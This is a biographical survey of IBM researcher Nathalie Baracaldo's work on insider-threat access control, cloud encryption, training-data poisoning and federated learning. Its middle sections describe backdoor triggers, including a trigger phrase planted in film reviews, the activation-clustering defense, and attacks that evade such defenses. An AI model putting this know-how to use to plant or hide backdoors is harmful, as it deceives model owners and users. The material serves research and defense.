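# Nathalie Baracaldo: a career in security, from a Pittsburgh doctorate to AI security at IBM Research

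## Doctoral work on insider threats at the University of Pittsburgh, to 2016

Nathalie Baracaldo is a computer scientist at IBM Research who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. IBM Research's *People* page lists her as manager of AI Security and Privacy Solutions and senior research scientist. Her doctorate dealt with an older security problem, how an organization can guard against people who already have access to its systems.

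Three terms from machine learning recur throughout her work. A model is a program whose behavior depends on numbers called parameters. Training fits those numbers to a collection of examples, called the training data. In a spam filter, for instance, the parameters are fitted to messages that people have already sorted into wanted and unwanted.

### Education

Baracaldo earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and industrial engineering from the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia in 2006, and a master's in computer science there in 2008. She received the master's cum laude, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Meet Nathalie Baracaldo, Ph.D. in IS*. She was undecided between finance and information security until an internship at a bank let her try both and she chose security, as she told Howell (2020) in *Nathalie Baracaldo, IBM Research*. In her dissertation, *Tackling Insider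 Threats Using Risk-and-Trust Aware Access Control Approaches*, Baracaldo (2016) also thanks her master's adviser, Milton Quiroga, for getting her interested in the field.

She wrote her dissertation at Pittsburgh's School of Information Sciences under James Joshi, director of the LERSAIS security laboratory, with support from the US National Science Foundation. During those years she did two internships at IBM. She defended on January 7, 2016, before three Pittsburgh faculty members (Joshi, Prashant Krishnamurthy and Balaji Palanisamy) and Heiko Ludwig, a research manager at IBM.

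### Why valid credentials are not enough

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organization's systems will do harm, deliberately or by accident. Baracaldo's best-known example is Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked an estimated 200,000 classified documents from the US National Security Agency. She also cites a 2014 survey in which insiders accounted for 28 percent of reported security incidents. Her work mainly addresses deliberate attacks, though parts of it cover carelessness.

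Systems usually rely on access control to decide whether a user may perform a requested action. In role-based access control (RBAC), permissions belong to job roles, and users get them by activating roles the organization has assigned to them. Bijon, Krishnan and Sandhu, in *A Framework for Risk-Aware Role Based Access Control*, describe RBAC as a dominant form of access control in both industry and academia. RBAC has some built-in protection against abuse. For example, separation-of-duty rules can stop one person from both ordering goods and approving the payment.

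RBAC doesn't take users' behavior into account. Baracaldo writes that a user who can prove he is an engineer gets all of an engineer's permissions, even while his behavior suggests an attack. An outsider who has taken over an employee's account with malware can exploit the same gap. In the lecture slides *Insider Threats*, Joshi calls such systems "highly static". Limiting everyone to the minimum permissions helps only partly, because insiders abuse the privileges they need to do their jobs.

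Other researchers had already tried to add trust or risk to RBAC. Several attached a trust threshold to each role without explaining how to set it. Salim and colleagues proposed giving users a budget to spend on risky permissions, so that they would learn to be frugal. Baracaldo objects that a disgruntled employee about to quit has no reason to save, and could spend the whole budget on one malicious act.

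### Risk, trust and the choice of roles

Baracaldo's own approach is to derive the threshold from the damage a user could do. Baracaldo and Joshi set out the first version in *A trust-and-risk aware RBAC framework* (2012) and followed it with a journal article, *An adaptive risk management and access control framework to mitigate insider threats* (2013). In her dissertation, she presents this work as the most general of its three frameworks.

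The calculation starts with a single permission *p* in a context *c*, such as the office network or a home connection. Its risk is the expected cost of misuse, added up over every possible misuse *x*:

risk(p, c) = Σ Pr[x | c] × cost(x)

Baracaldo illustrates this with a soap manufacturer. A leak of the supplier list would cost $30,000 and has a probability of 0.1, which gives a risk of $3,000. Malicious use of the command that halts the machines would cost $20,000, but three administrators must approve that command, so she puts the probability at 0.005 and the risk at $100.

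A user can also learn things without permission to see them, by combining permitted pieces. The administrator therefore supplies a list of inference rules, each naming a smallest set of permissions that together reveal some further item. The system keeps a history of what each user has accessed. When user *u* asks to activate a set of roles *R*, the risk covers the permissions that the roles grant and any forbidden item that the user could newly work out:

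risk(R, c, u) = Σ risk(p, c), over all *p* that *R* grants or newly reveals to *u*

Dividing by the total risk of all permissions in the organization turns this into a trust threshold between 0 and 1:

threshold(R, c, u) = risk(R, c, u) ÷ (total risk of all permissions in context *c*)

Each user has a trust value on the same scale, which drops when monitoring detects suspicious behavior. The user can activate the roles only if that value reaches the threshold. If it falls during an open session, the system checks again whether to withdraw the privileges. For this framework, Baracaldo relies on existing anomaly-detection tools to calculate the trust value, so its protection is limited by how well those tools work.

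Several combinations of roles can often satisfy the same request, so the framework looks for the lowest-risk one that covers every requested permission, stays within the user's trust and breaks no separation-of-duty rule or cap on simultaneous users. The search first discards roles whose own threshold exceeds the user's trust. It then builds sets one role at a time, dropping roles that would break a rule or add no missing permission. For each remaining role, it explores one branch with the role and one without. When a set covers the request, the search keeps it if it is less risky than the best so far, or equally risky with fewer roles. Baracaldo proves that this method finds the lowest-risk combination. Because the search is exhaustive, each extra role doubles the number of branches in the worst case.

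In an example with invented numbers, a firm has five permissions, each with a risk value: reading department payroll totals ($100), reading the staff rota ($100), reading the supplier list ($200), approving payments ($600) and reading individual salaries ($1,000). The total is $2,000. A user with a trust value of 0.5 asks for the payroll totals, which two of her roles let her read. She is not allowed to see individual salaries, but one department has a single employee, so anyone who knows both the rota and the payroll totals can work out that person's salary.

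| Role | Permissions | Risk and threshold, rota not yet read | Risk and threshold, rota already read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Payroll totals, supplier list | $300; 0.15 | $1,300; 0.65 |
| Controller | Payroll totals, payment approval | $700; 0.35 | $1,700; 0.85 |

If the user has never opened the rota, she is trusted enough for either role, and the system activates Planner because it exposes the firm to less risk. If she read the rota last week, either role would let her complete the inference, so both thresholds exceed 0.5 and the system refuses the same request.

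One weakness of the formula is that the threshold, which is a share of the organization's total risk, shrinks as the organization grows. In a company with 1,000 equally risky permissions, a role that grants ten of them has a threshold of 0.01, so almost anyone would pass the trust check. The check restricts access more when a few permissions carry much of the risk, or when a user requests many permissions at once.

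Baracaldo tested the framework on randomly generated policies with up to about 100 roles, assigning each permission a random risk from 0 to 100. She compared her rule with the traditional one, which activates as few roles as possible. The difference in risk depended on the links in the role hierarchy. A link can let a senior role inherit a junior role's permissions, let the senior role's holder activate the junior role, or do both. When every link did both, the traditional rule always chose a riskier set of roles. It did so 95 percent of the time with an even mix of links, and 51 percent of the time with inheritance alone. When links only allowed activation, the two rules chose equally risky sets. Her rule needed no more roles than the traditional one and took about the same computing time.

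In another test she lowered the trust values of 20, 40 and 60 percent of the users, and the system granted fewer requests as that share grew. This result follows from the rule. The test confirms that the program enforces the policy, but it does not show whether a real attacker's trust value would fall before the attacker did damage.

### Missed obligations as a warning sign

The dissertation's obligation framework does include a way to calculate trust. Baracaldo and Joshi published it in 2013 as *Beyond Accountability*. The framework covers duties that a user takes on after receiving access. For instance, US health privacy law requires a doctor to answer a patient's request for her records within 30 days. Nothing guarantees that the user will fulfill these duties once the system has granted access.

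Baracaldo treats this weakness as a source of information. Disregard for authority and lack of dependability are among the early signs listed in psychological research on insider attackers. Employers have trouble measuring these traits because reading private email is invasive and colleagues' opinions are subjective. She argues that a log of missed duties avoids both problems and is always up to date.

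Each obligation has a criticality between 0 and 1, and a user may take on only those whose criticality does not exceed his trust value. Trust itself is a weighted sum:

trust = α × recent record + β × past record + γ × change − peer penalty

The recent record is the share of duties fulfilled, with critical duties counting for more, so a saboteur cannot appear trustworthy by doing only the trivial ones. The change term is the recent record minus the past record. Its weight γ is larger for a decline than for an improvement, so trust is lost faster than it is regained. The penalty applies to a user who accounts for a far larger share of a duty's violations than of its assignments.

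In simulations with 15 obligations, a user who started out fully trusted missed more and more of them. After the fifth time step he could no longer obtain permissions that carried the most critical obligations (0.9), and around the seventeenth his trust fell below 0.6. Another user, starting from 0.5, needed twenty periods without a missed obligation to return to 0.8.

If a whole group of users misses the same duty, the cause may be an outdated rule rather than bad intent, so Baracaldo added a clustering step that groups users by the duties they miss and shows the groups to an administrator. On ten artificial logs with planted patterns, the best of six methods reached an average purity of 0.70, where 1 would mean that no cluster mixed users from different patterns. That is enough to help an administrator decide where to look, but hardly enough to accuse anyone. The simulations included no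 real employees, so the link between missed duties and hostile intent rests on the earlier psychological studies.

### G-SIR: location and social ties

The third framework, G-SIR (Geo-Social Insider Threat Resilient Access Control Framework), adds information on where users are and whom they know. It grew out of *Geo-Social-RBAC*, a 2014 paper by Baracaldo, Palanisamy and Joshi on access rules that depend on where a user is and who is with them. Insiders can exploit such rules. For example, if a file opens only when two colleagues are in the room, an insider can recruit or trick two colleagues.

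G-SIR therefore sorts the people nearby into enablers, whose presence supports a request, and inhibitors, whose presence should block it, such as a consultant working for a competitor. The system disregards a group of enablers if they are too likely to be colluding with the requester, or if any of them is in a place their role forbids. Roles can also require people to follow a certain path beforehand (a doctor must pass through the sanitizing facility before entering the neonatal unit) or impose duties afterward, such as staying out of the server room for a month.

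The last check weighs the probability of an attack against the stakes. The organization rates four outcomes from 0 to 100: granting or refusing a request that is an attack, and granting or refusing one that is honest. The system grants access only if the estimated probability of an attack is below the break-even point, where granting and refusing have equal expected value. In Baracaldo's example, a doctor requests a patient's record. The break-even point is 0.85 if the doctor is in the emergency room, where a wrongful refusal could be fatal, and 0.71 if the doctor is at home. If the estimated probability of an attack is 0.8, the system grants the request from the emergency room and refuses the one from home.

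For the evaluation she simulated an eight-hour day in a building 300 feet square, usually with 250 users who moved about at random. She compared G-SIR with an older system, Geo-Social-RBAC, and averaged 30 runs for each measurement. G-SIR classified as malicious, and refused, about a third of the requests that Geo-Social-RBAC granted. Measured against all the threats in the simulation, the gain was much smaller, because most threats were requests from users who lacked the role, and both systems stop those. In one experiment the gain ranged from 3.5 to 5.9 percent, depending on how many inhibitors were present.

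Even the larger figure should be read with caution, because the simulation counted a request as a threat when it broke one of G-SIR's own rules. The older system has no rules on inhibitors, collusion or suspicious requesters, so it was bound to miss those threats. The one-third figure therefore reflects how often the simulation produced such situations, and real attacks may be rarer or look different.

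Another experiment added errors of up to 0.4 in either direction to the estimates of attack probability. G-SIR then missed an average of 5.4 attacks while stopping more than 123,000, but it also turned away more honest users. Baracaldo attributes the small number of misses partly to the many decisions that never use the estimate. Baracaldo, Palanisamy and Joshi later published the framework as a journal article, *G-SIR* (2019).

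### Limits of the approach

Baracaldo writes that a lack of real data limited the G-SIR experiments. Researchers had no reliable records of insider attacks to test against and no standard measures of success, and nobody had studied what abnormal movement around a workplace looks like. Her simulation also assumed accurate locations and a fixed social network, although in practice insiders could fake either one.

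Her closing chapter describes attacks that the frameworks would not stop. All the frameworks rely on every request passing through a single checkpoint, so someone who exploits a flaw in the operating system or copies an unencrypted disk goes undetected. A patient attacker can introduce odd behavior gradually, until the monitoring software classifies it as normal. An employee with an exemplary record may do great damage in a moment of rage, with one or two accesses and no warning. The inference rules track each user separately, so they miss colleagues who pool what they know.

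The frameworks need continuous data on employees' conduct, and G-SIR also needs data on their movements and relationships. Baracaldo assumed that an employer could collect all this without constraint, and left the legal, ethical and privacy questions to future work. She told Howell that when she presented the research, some of the comments were about privacy.

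## The move to IBM Research and work on poisoned training data, to 2023

Baracaldo's first IBM internship was at the company's Almaden Research Center in San Jose, California, where she worked on a cryptography project. She liked it enough to return for a second summer to work on cloud security. She told Howell that IBM offered her a job as a research staff member when she graduated.

### Encrypted data in the cloud

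Her early work at IBM dealt with a side effect of encryption. Storage providers save space by compressing data and by deduplication, which means keeping one copy of content uploaded more than once. Neither works on encrypted data, because encryption removes the patterns that compression relies on and produces a different result each time the same file is encrypted. Clients who encrypt everything before uploading it therefore need more storage and pay more.

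Baracaldo and her co-authors proposed a solution in a workshop paper, *Reconciling End-to-End Confidentiality and Data Reduction In Cloud Storage* (2014). The patent application *Shared Data Encryption and Confidentiality* (Androulaki, Baracaldo and colleagues, 2017) describes a component on the provider's side called the decrypter. With permission, it fetches the client's master key, decrypts the incoming data and compresses it. It then encrypts the result with a new key and encrypts, or "wraps", that key with the client's master key. If a second client uploads the same content, the decrypter keeps the one stored copy and wraps its key again with the second client's master key, so that each client can open the shared copy with their own master key.

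In strict end-to-end encryption, only the client controls the keys. Here the decrypter handles readable data, so confidentiality depends on how well the provider protects that component. According to the security analysis in the 2014 paper, the framework is secure against malicious cloud administrators, other customers and law enforcement agencies. The prototype saved considerable space but made writes slower. Patent Leaderboard's *Nathalie Baracaldo* lists six IBM patents from this research, granted between 2016 and 2019, all with her, Elli Androulaki, Joseph Glider and Alessandro Sorniotti as inventors.

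After joining IBM full time, Baracaldo worked on *rSLA*, a framework for monitoring whether cloud providers deliver the service quality promised in their contracts. In a pilot, it cut the time needed to onboard a new client from months to weeks. She also worked on data provenance, the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. In the 2016 paper *Data Provenance Model for Internet of Things (IoT) Systems*, she, Olufowobi, Engel and colleagues argued that such records could make networks of connected devices more dependable. Provenance soon became the basis of her first defense for machine learning.

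### Two aims of poisoning

Baracaldo then proposed her own project on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers manipulate models and how to stop them. It focused on poisoning, which means tampering with training data to damage or steer the model trained on it. An attacker doesn't need access to the model to do this. Companies often train on product reviews, social media posts, sensor readings or labels supplied by paid crowd workers, and an attacker can contribute to any of these.

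She told Howell that attackers may want to make a model so inaccurate that its owner can't use it, or to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger they chose. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated a backdoor in 2017 by including in a training set pictures of stop signs with a special sticker, labeled as speed limit signs. The model identified ordinary signs correctly but misclassified a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. Baracaldo considers backdoors particularly worrying because attackers can cause errors at will once the model is in use. Standard tests miss the problem because the test images don't contain the trigger.

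### Testing data by its origin

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, a 2017 paper by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, proposed a defense against attacks that degrade a model's performance. An existing method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), measures how each training example affects a model's accuracy. It can miss poisoned data because a single example seldom changes accuracy much, and it is slow because the model must be retrained for every example. Baracaldo's team reasoned that an attacker can usually corrupt only some of the data sources, such as a few sensors or credit card accounts, so their method tests all the data from one source together.

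The method requires provenance records that an attacker can't forge and, in its main version, a set of examples known to be clean. For each source *s*, the program trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without that source. It discards the source if

accuracy(trained without *s*) > accuracy(trained with *s*)

where it measures both accuracies on the trusted examples.

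A second version works without trusted examples. The program randomly assigns half of each source's data to training and half to evaluation. When it tests a source, it removes that source's data from both halves, because false labels in the evaluation data would distort the result. In a simulation with 200 honest examples and 30 poisoned ones, a model trained on everything scored 82 percent. Removing the poisoned examples from the training half alone lowered the score to 78 percent, so the program would have kept the bad source. Removing them from both halves raised the score to 93 percent.

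The main experiments simulated a network of devices that supplied data to a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups. With ten honest devices and two compromised ones, an attack on synthetic data reduced accuracy by 20 percent on average. The defense began to help with 120 trusted examples, and detection was nearly perfect with 280. Against a different attack, on images of handwritten 4s and 0s, 90 trusted examples were enough for a large improvement. An improved version of RONI did worse than the defense against both attacks.

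The results were less consistent when the team varied the share of compromised devices. The table gives the rounded average accuracy, in percent, when each device supplied 50 examples.

| Devices compromised | All poison removed | No defense | Improved RONI | Provenance defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93 | 86 | 89 | 83 |
| 30% | 93 | 50 | 51 | 73 |
| 50% | 92 | 50 | 50 | 83 |
| 70% | 91 | 50 | 50 | 56 |

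With 10 percent of devices compromised, the defense did slightly worse than no defense. Baracaldo and colleagues warn about false alarms, since each one discards all of an honest device's data. At 30 and 50 percent, the defense greatly improved a model that otherwise did no better than guessing. In another experiment, with 100 examples per device, the defense stopped helping once half the devices were compromised. By then, both models in each comparison had learned from largely poisoned data.

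These tests also used a simple attack, in which compromised devices sent only poisoned data and honest ones sent none. The authors left collusion between sources and fuller testing of the version without trusted data to future work. A follow-up paper on connected devices won a best paper award at an IEEE conference in July 2018, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a project description from that year.

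### Activation clustering

The provenance defense detects poisoned data by a loss of accuracy, so it can't find a backdoor, which doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) presented a different approach. Baracaldo and her seven co-authors believed it was the first method to find backdoor poison without any trusted data.

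The method applies to neural networks, models that pass an input through successive layers of simple units. Each unit produces a number, called its activation. A poisoned network labels a real speed limit sign "speed limit" because it detects the features of a speed limit sign. It gives the same label to a stop sign with the attacker's sticker because it detects the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected the activations to show this difference.

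The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
2. Separate the records by label, so that all the examples labeled "speed limit" are together.
3. Reduce each record to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a statistical technique that separates mixed signals. With too many dimensions, distances between records become a poor guide to which ones are alike.
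4. Split the records for each label into two clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that groups each record with the nearer of two centers and adjusts the centers until the groups settle.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned. This step is necessary because *k*-means produces two clusters even when all the data is clean.
6. Repair the model.

For step 5 the authors recommend a test called exclusionary reclassification. It trains a new model without the suspect cluster, uses that model to classify the cluster, and calculates a score:

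score = (examples classified as their given label) ÷ (examples classified as the most common other label)

By default, a score below 1 marks a cluster as poisoned. Suppose a suspect cluster contains 500 images labeled "speed limit" (the numbers are invented). If the new model classifies 10 of them as speed limits and 400 as stop signs, the score is 0.025 and the cluster is probably poisoned. If it classifies 450 as speed limits and 30 as yield signs, the score is 15 and the cluster is probably clean.

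Chen and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and one text dataset. They reported accuracy and the F1 score, which is high only if the method finds most of the poisoned data and raises few false alarms.

| Data | Trigger and false label | Share poisoned | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Inverted pixels in a corner; each digit labeled as the next one | 10% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
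| LISA (traffic signs) | Image of a sticky note on a stop sign; labeled "speed limit" | 15% and 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | "travelerthehorse" at the end of a positive review; labeled negative | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Results on MNIST were nearly identical with 15 and 33 percent poison. When the authors clustered the raw images instead of the activations, accuracy at 10 percent poison was only 58.6 percent and the F1 score 15.8 percent. To test whether natural variety within a class would make the method less accurate, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Accuracy was still 99.9 percent.

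Exclusionary reclassification separated poisoned clusters, which scored at most 0.13, from clean ones, which scored at least 3.54, but it requires extra training. Two quicker tests were less reliable. One checks for an unusually small cluster, but a clean class sometimes split 70 to 30, almost the same as a traffic-sign class with 30 percent poison. The other uses the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the two clusters are, but two poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10, while some clean ones reached 0.11.

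To repair the model, the owner can give the poisoned examples their correct labels and continue training. On MNIST with 33 percent poison, this reduced the error rate from 31–35 percent, depending on the digit, to at most 1.6 percent. The repair took 14 passes through the relabeled examples, compared with 80 through the full data for training from scratch. In late 2022, IBM received two patents on ways to analyze the clusters, both naming Baracaldo, Bryant Chen and Heiko Ludwig, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Nathalie Baracaldo Angel*.

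### Attacks that hide the difference

The main objection to activation clustering is that poisoned and clean data may look alike inside the network. Chen and colleagues had considered this, but saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to make poisoned examples produce activations like those of the target class, whatever network and training settings the victim chose. They called for further work.

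*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) presented attacks that, by poisoning the training data alone, greatly reduced the separation between poisoned and clean examples and defeated several defenses that depend on it. An observer who already knew which examples were poisoned could still see some difference, but that is little help to a defender who doesn't know.

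Activation clustering examines only the last hidden layer, where even attacks not specially designed to evade detection can be hard to spot. In experiments for *FLARE* (2024), a later defense, poisoned data from one version of the sticker-style attack stood out in the early and middle layers but less so in the deeper ones. With another attack, WaNet, poisoned and clean data overlapped in most layers. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes that a trigger as subtle as a single changed pixel can make the two hard to separate.

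The silhouette test did badly in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), where many clean image sets scored as high as sets containing backdoor examples. This result is weaker evidence than the attacks designed to evade detection, because it used triggers found in normally trained models, whereas Chen and colleagues designed their method for deliberately poisoned training data. The evasive attacks suggest that the near-perfect 2018 scores apply to fairly conspicuous triggers and to attackers who aren't trying to defeat this kind of defense.

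### What defenses cost

In 2023 Baracaldo and colleagues published *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, a comparison of several defenses against poisoned training data. They measured how well each defense resisted poisoning and whether it made the model less accurate for particular groups within the data. Many of the defenses improved security but made the model less fair. This could happen, for instance, if a filter that deletes unusual examples removes a larger share of a small group than of a large one. The team recommended adding its fairness measure to the standard evaluation of defenses.

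### GARD and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

In 2019, while Baracaldo was working on poisoning, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program on the same problem. According to DARPA (2019), existing defenses protected against specific attacks defined in advance, and GARD was meant to produce a new generation of defenses. Baracaldo, by then leading a team, was a primary investigator for GARD at IBM, according to the University of Pittsburgh.

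IBM researchers in Dublin also took part. Their manager, Mathieu Sinn, and his team had created the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source software library, according to InfoconDB's *Mathieu Sinn*. Chen and colleagues had released activation clustering through the toolbox in 2018, so other researchers could run the method on their own models and test attacks against it.

In December 2021, DARPA released a testbed, datasets and tools from GARD to help researchers evaluate defenses (DARPA, 2021). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the agency had passed some of the program's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes AI use across the department. GARD was scheduled to wind down in fiscal year 2024, according to budget documents.

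## Federated learning, leadership of a research group and honors, 2018 to 2022

Baracaldo told Howell that the comments about privacy at her insider-threat talks were one reason she later turned to the subject. She wanted useful machine learning models that didn't leak their training data. Her main approach was federated learning, in which several parties train one model together by sharing model updates but not their raw data.

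### One round of federated learning

Organizations often can't gather their training data in one place, as Ludwig, Baracaldo and colleagues (2020) explain in *IBM Federated Learning*. Banks that want to catch money launderers can't share transaction records, and hospitals can't share patient data. Some privacy laws keep data within a country, which can stop a company from combining its own customer databases. Sometimes there is too much data to move.

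In the usual arrangement, a central program called the aggregator coordinates the training. For a neural network, one round works like this:

1. The aggregator sends the model's current parameters to every party.
2. Each party trains the model further on its own data.
3. Each party sends back its new parameters and the number of examples it used.
4. The aggregator averages the replies and uses the result to start the next round.

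The standard method, FedAvg, gives more weight to parties with more data. If party *i* has *nᵢ* examples and returns the value *wᵢ* for some parameter, the new value is

w = Σ nᵢwᵢ ÷ Σ nᵢ

Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, and return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for the same parameter (the numbers are invented). The new value is the average weighted by record count, (200 + 1,200 + 3,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.44. If the hospitals want to keep their record counts private, the aggregator can take a simple average, which gives 0.37.

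The raw data never leaves the hospitals, but the updates depend on it and can reveal parts of it. In *HybridAlpha*, Xu, Baracaldo and colleagues (2019) give the example of a text classifier with a separate input for each word in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the parameters for words that occur in a party's documents, so anyone who sees which parameters changed can tell which words the party used. An attacker who repeatedly queries the finished model may also be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and so whether that person was a patient at one of the hospitals.

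### The hybrid method: less noise for the same guarantee

Differential privacy limits what an output can reveal about any one record. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in a single record. A randomized procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *O*,

Pr[output from D is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from D′ is in O] + δ

A small ε means adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. One way to meet the condition is to add noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance S²σ². *S* is the most that one record can change the output, and a larger σ gives stronger privacy.

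In the simplest federated version, called local differential privacy, each party adds the full amount of noise to its own update. With ten parties, that amount goes into the model ten times, which can make the model much less accurate.

*A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Truex et al., 2018) describes how to reduce the noise by adding encryption. Stacey Truex, the first of its seven authors, was at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Baracaldo, the second, and the other five were at IBM's Almaden laboratory. Each party encrypts its update with a form of the Paillier scheme, which lets the aggregator add up encrypted numbers without reading them. The parties hold shares of the decryption key and use them to decrypt only the total.

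The method depends on a trust parameter *t*, the minimum number of parties, out of *n*, that are honest and don't collude. Decryption requires *n* − *t* + 1 parties, one more than the largest possible group of colluders. Since nobody can read an individual update, each party can add a smaller amount of noise:

noise per party ~ N(0, S²σ² ÷ (t − 1))

Colluders know their own noise and can subtract it from the total, so the honest parties' noise must be enough by itself. The divisor therefore depends on the number of honest parties. Dividing by *t* − 1 instead of *t* leaves enough noise even if one honest party subtracts its own share.

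For example, suppose S²σ² is 1 and ten parties take part. With local differential privacy, the noise in the total has a variance of 10. The hybrid method reduces this to about 1.1 if all ten parties are honest, and to 2 if only six are. When a party can't trust any of the others, the method has no advantage over local noise. Truex and colleagues consider that case unrealistic, because a party that suspects everyone else has little reason to take part.

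They also assume an "honest but curious" aggregator, which follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the messages. The privacy guarantee covers individual records but not general facts about a party, such as how common a disease is at one hospital.

The team tested the method on a neural network that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with the data divided among ten parties. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. For comparison, the last column gives the scores for training with noise when a single owner holds all the data.

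| Privacy setting | Local noise | Hybrid method | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 (strictest) | 0.723 | 0.90 | about 0.95 |
| ε = 2 | 0.864 | 0.957 | 0.960 |
| ε = 8 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.973 |

The hybrid method helped most at the strictest setting, which requires the most noise. With support vector machines, it scored 0.85 when the team trusted only half the parties, compared with 0.75 for local noise. In another experiment, the team trained decision trees on nursery school applications. The hybrid method's accuracy held steady as the number of parties grew, while local noise reduced the score almost to that of random guessing already at 25 parties.

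For the decision trees, the team divided one dataset into equal parts. Real hospitals or banks differ in how much data they have and what it contains. Ludwig and colleagues list such differences among the challenges of federated learning. The results are good evidence that the method needs less noise, but weaker evidence of how accurate a model trained by real organizations would be.

### HybridAlpha: one message per round

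The hybrid method was slow because each training round took three message exchanges between the aggregator and the parties, and if a party dropped out, the others had to repeat the round with new keys. Runhua Xu, an intern from the University of Pittsburgh, worked with Baracaldo, Yi Zhou, Ali Anwar and Heiko Ludwig on a faster version, HybridAlpha.

HybridAlpha uses functional encryption, in which a key reveals only the result of one chosen calculation on the encrypted data. Each party sends a single encrypted update, and the aggregator then asks a trusted third party for a key that decrypts only the average. Some parties can drop out without disrupting the round, and new ones can join at any time because the third party creates spare keys at the start.

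This design gives the aggregator a new way to cheat, because it chooses the weights for the average. It could request a key that gives one party a weight of 1 and all the others 0. It could then read that party's update, which has only a fraction of the usual noise. Xu and colleagues therefore added a filter that rejects any request that covers fewer than *t* parties or gives them unequal weights, where *t* must be more than half the total. The filter would also reject the weighted average in the hospital example, so large and small parties must count equally.

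On the MNIST digits, HybridAlpha reduced training time by 68 percent and data transfer by 92 percent on average, compared with earlier encryption-based methods, and the models performed equally well. With ten parties, each needed about 4 seconds to encrypt the network's 118,110 parameters, down from about 35. The team simulated all the parties on one machine, so the times exclude network delays, which would probably have favored HybridAlpha because it sends fewer messages.

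The main drawback is the trusted third party. Xu and colleagues suggest that a central bank could serve as this party for banks, and a consulting firm for other industries. But *Balancing Privacy-Quality-Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques* (2026) notes that relying on such a body limits decentralization. Baracaldo also worked on this problem in the 2022 paper *DeTrust-FL*.

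Doing without the third party can make encryption slow. In tests for the 2026 paper, a decentralized form of functional encryption took more than 3,000 times as long to encrypt an update as CKKS, another scheme for calculating with encrypted numbers. HybridAlpha's speed advantage therefore doesn't extend to functional encryption in general. Researchers continue to combine encryption with differential privacy, as in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026), which cites HybridAlpha.

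### A framework for companies

Baracaldo told Howell that other companies working on federated learning focused heavily on smartphones, and that businesses needed very different solutions. Her team developed IBM Federated Learning, a Python library, to meet that need.

Phones running the same app usually store data in the same structure, but companies often don't, so the library gives each party a separate component that converts its records into a common format. Few employees know machine learning, distributed systems and cryptography, so the library lets data scientists keep models they have written with common tools such as Keras or PyTorch and set up the federated training by editing configuration files. With some types of connection, a party doesn't need to open its network to incoming traffic.

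The library also supports models that aren't trained by averaging parameters. To build a decision tree, for example, the aggregator requests counts of each party's records in certain categories and uses the totals to choose the next branch. The aggregator does most of the computing here, whereas with neural networks the parties do.

Users can choose among several privacy protections, including the hybrid method and HybridAlpha. A company combining data from its own clouds may need less protection than a group of competitors. The library also offers alternatives to simple averaging, such as Krum, that are meant to withstand faulty or malicious updates. These alternatives connect the library to Baracaldo's work on poisoning. The white paper explains the design but includes no performance tests.

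In February 2020, Baracaldo said the team was working with four companies. The University of Pittsburgh credits her with leading the framework's design and reports that it became part of Watson Machine Learning, an IBM product.

### Her group and collaborators

Baracaldo told Howell that she started the federated learning project and that it "kept growing and growing" until she had her own group. By February 2020 she was leading the AI Security and Privacy Solutions team, which included specialists in machine learning, differential privacy, security and computer systems. She thought she probably wouldn't have had the opportunity to manage if she hadn't told colleagues she wanted to.

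Her longest collaboration at IBM has been with Heiko Ludwig, who served on her dissertation committee. Their earliest joint patent under her main inventor record dates from January 2018 and is about performance in data storage and analysis systems. At least 17 of the 25 newest patents on Ludwig's page in Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* also name Baracaldo. They were the first two of the white paper's 24 authors.

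In 2022 Springer published *Federated Learning: A Comprehensive Overview of Methods and Applications*, which they edited together. The bibliography database CSAuthors lists Baracaldo as an author of seven of its chapters, on subjects including data leakage, fairness, tree-based models and the detection of financial crime.

Yi Zhou and Ali Anwar worked with her on both privacy methods. Zhou was also first author of *Single-Shot General Hyper-Parameter Optimization for Federated Learning* (2023), which is about choosing the settings that control training. Parikshit Ram, Theodoros Salonidis and Horst Samulowitz were among the co-authors, according to ML Anthology. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), Baracaldo, Anwar, Syed Zawad, Pin-Yu Chen and others studied how differences between the parties' data affect a federated model's robustness. Zhou, Anwar, Zawad and Kamala Varma share a patent with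 her on resisting faulty or malicious parties. Patent Leaderboard dates it to December 2024.

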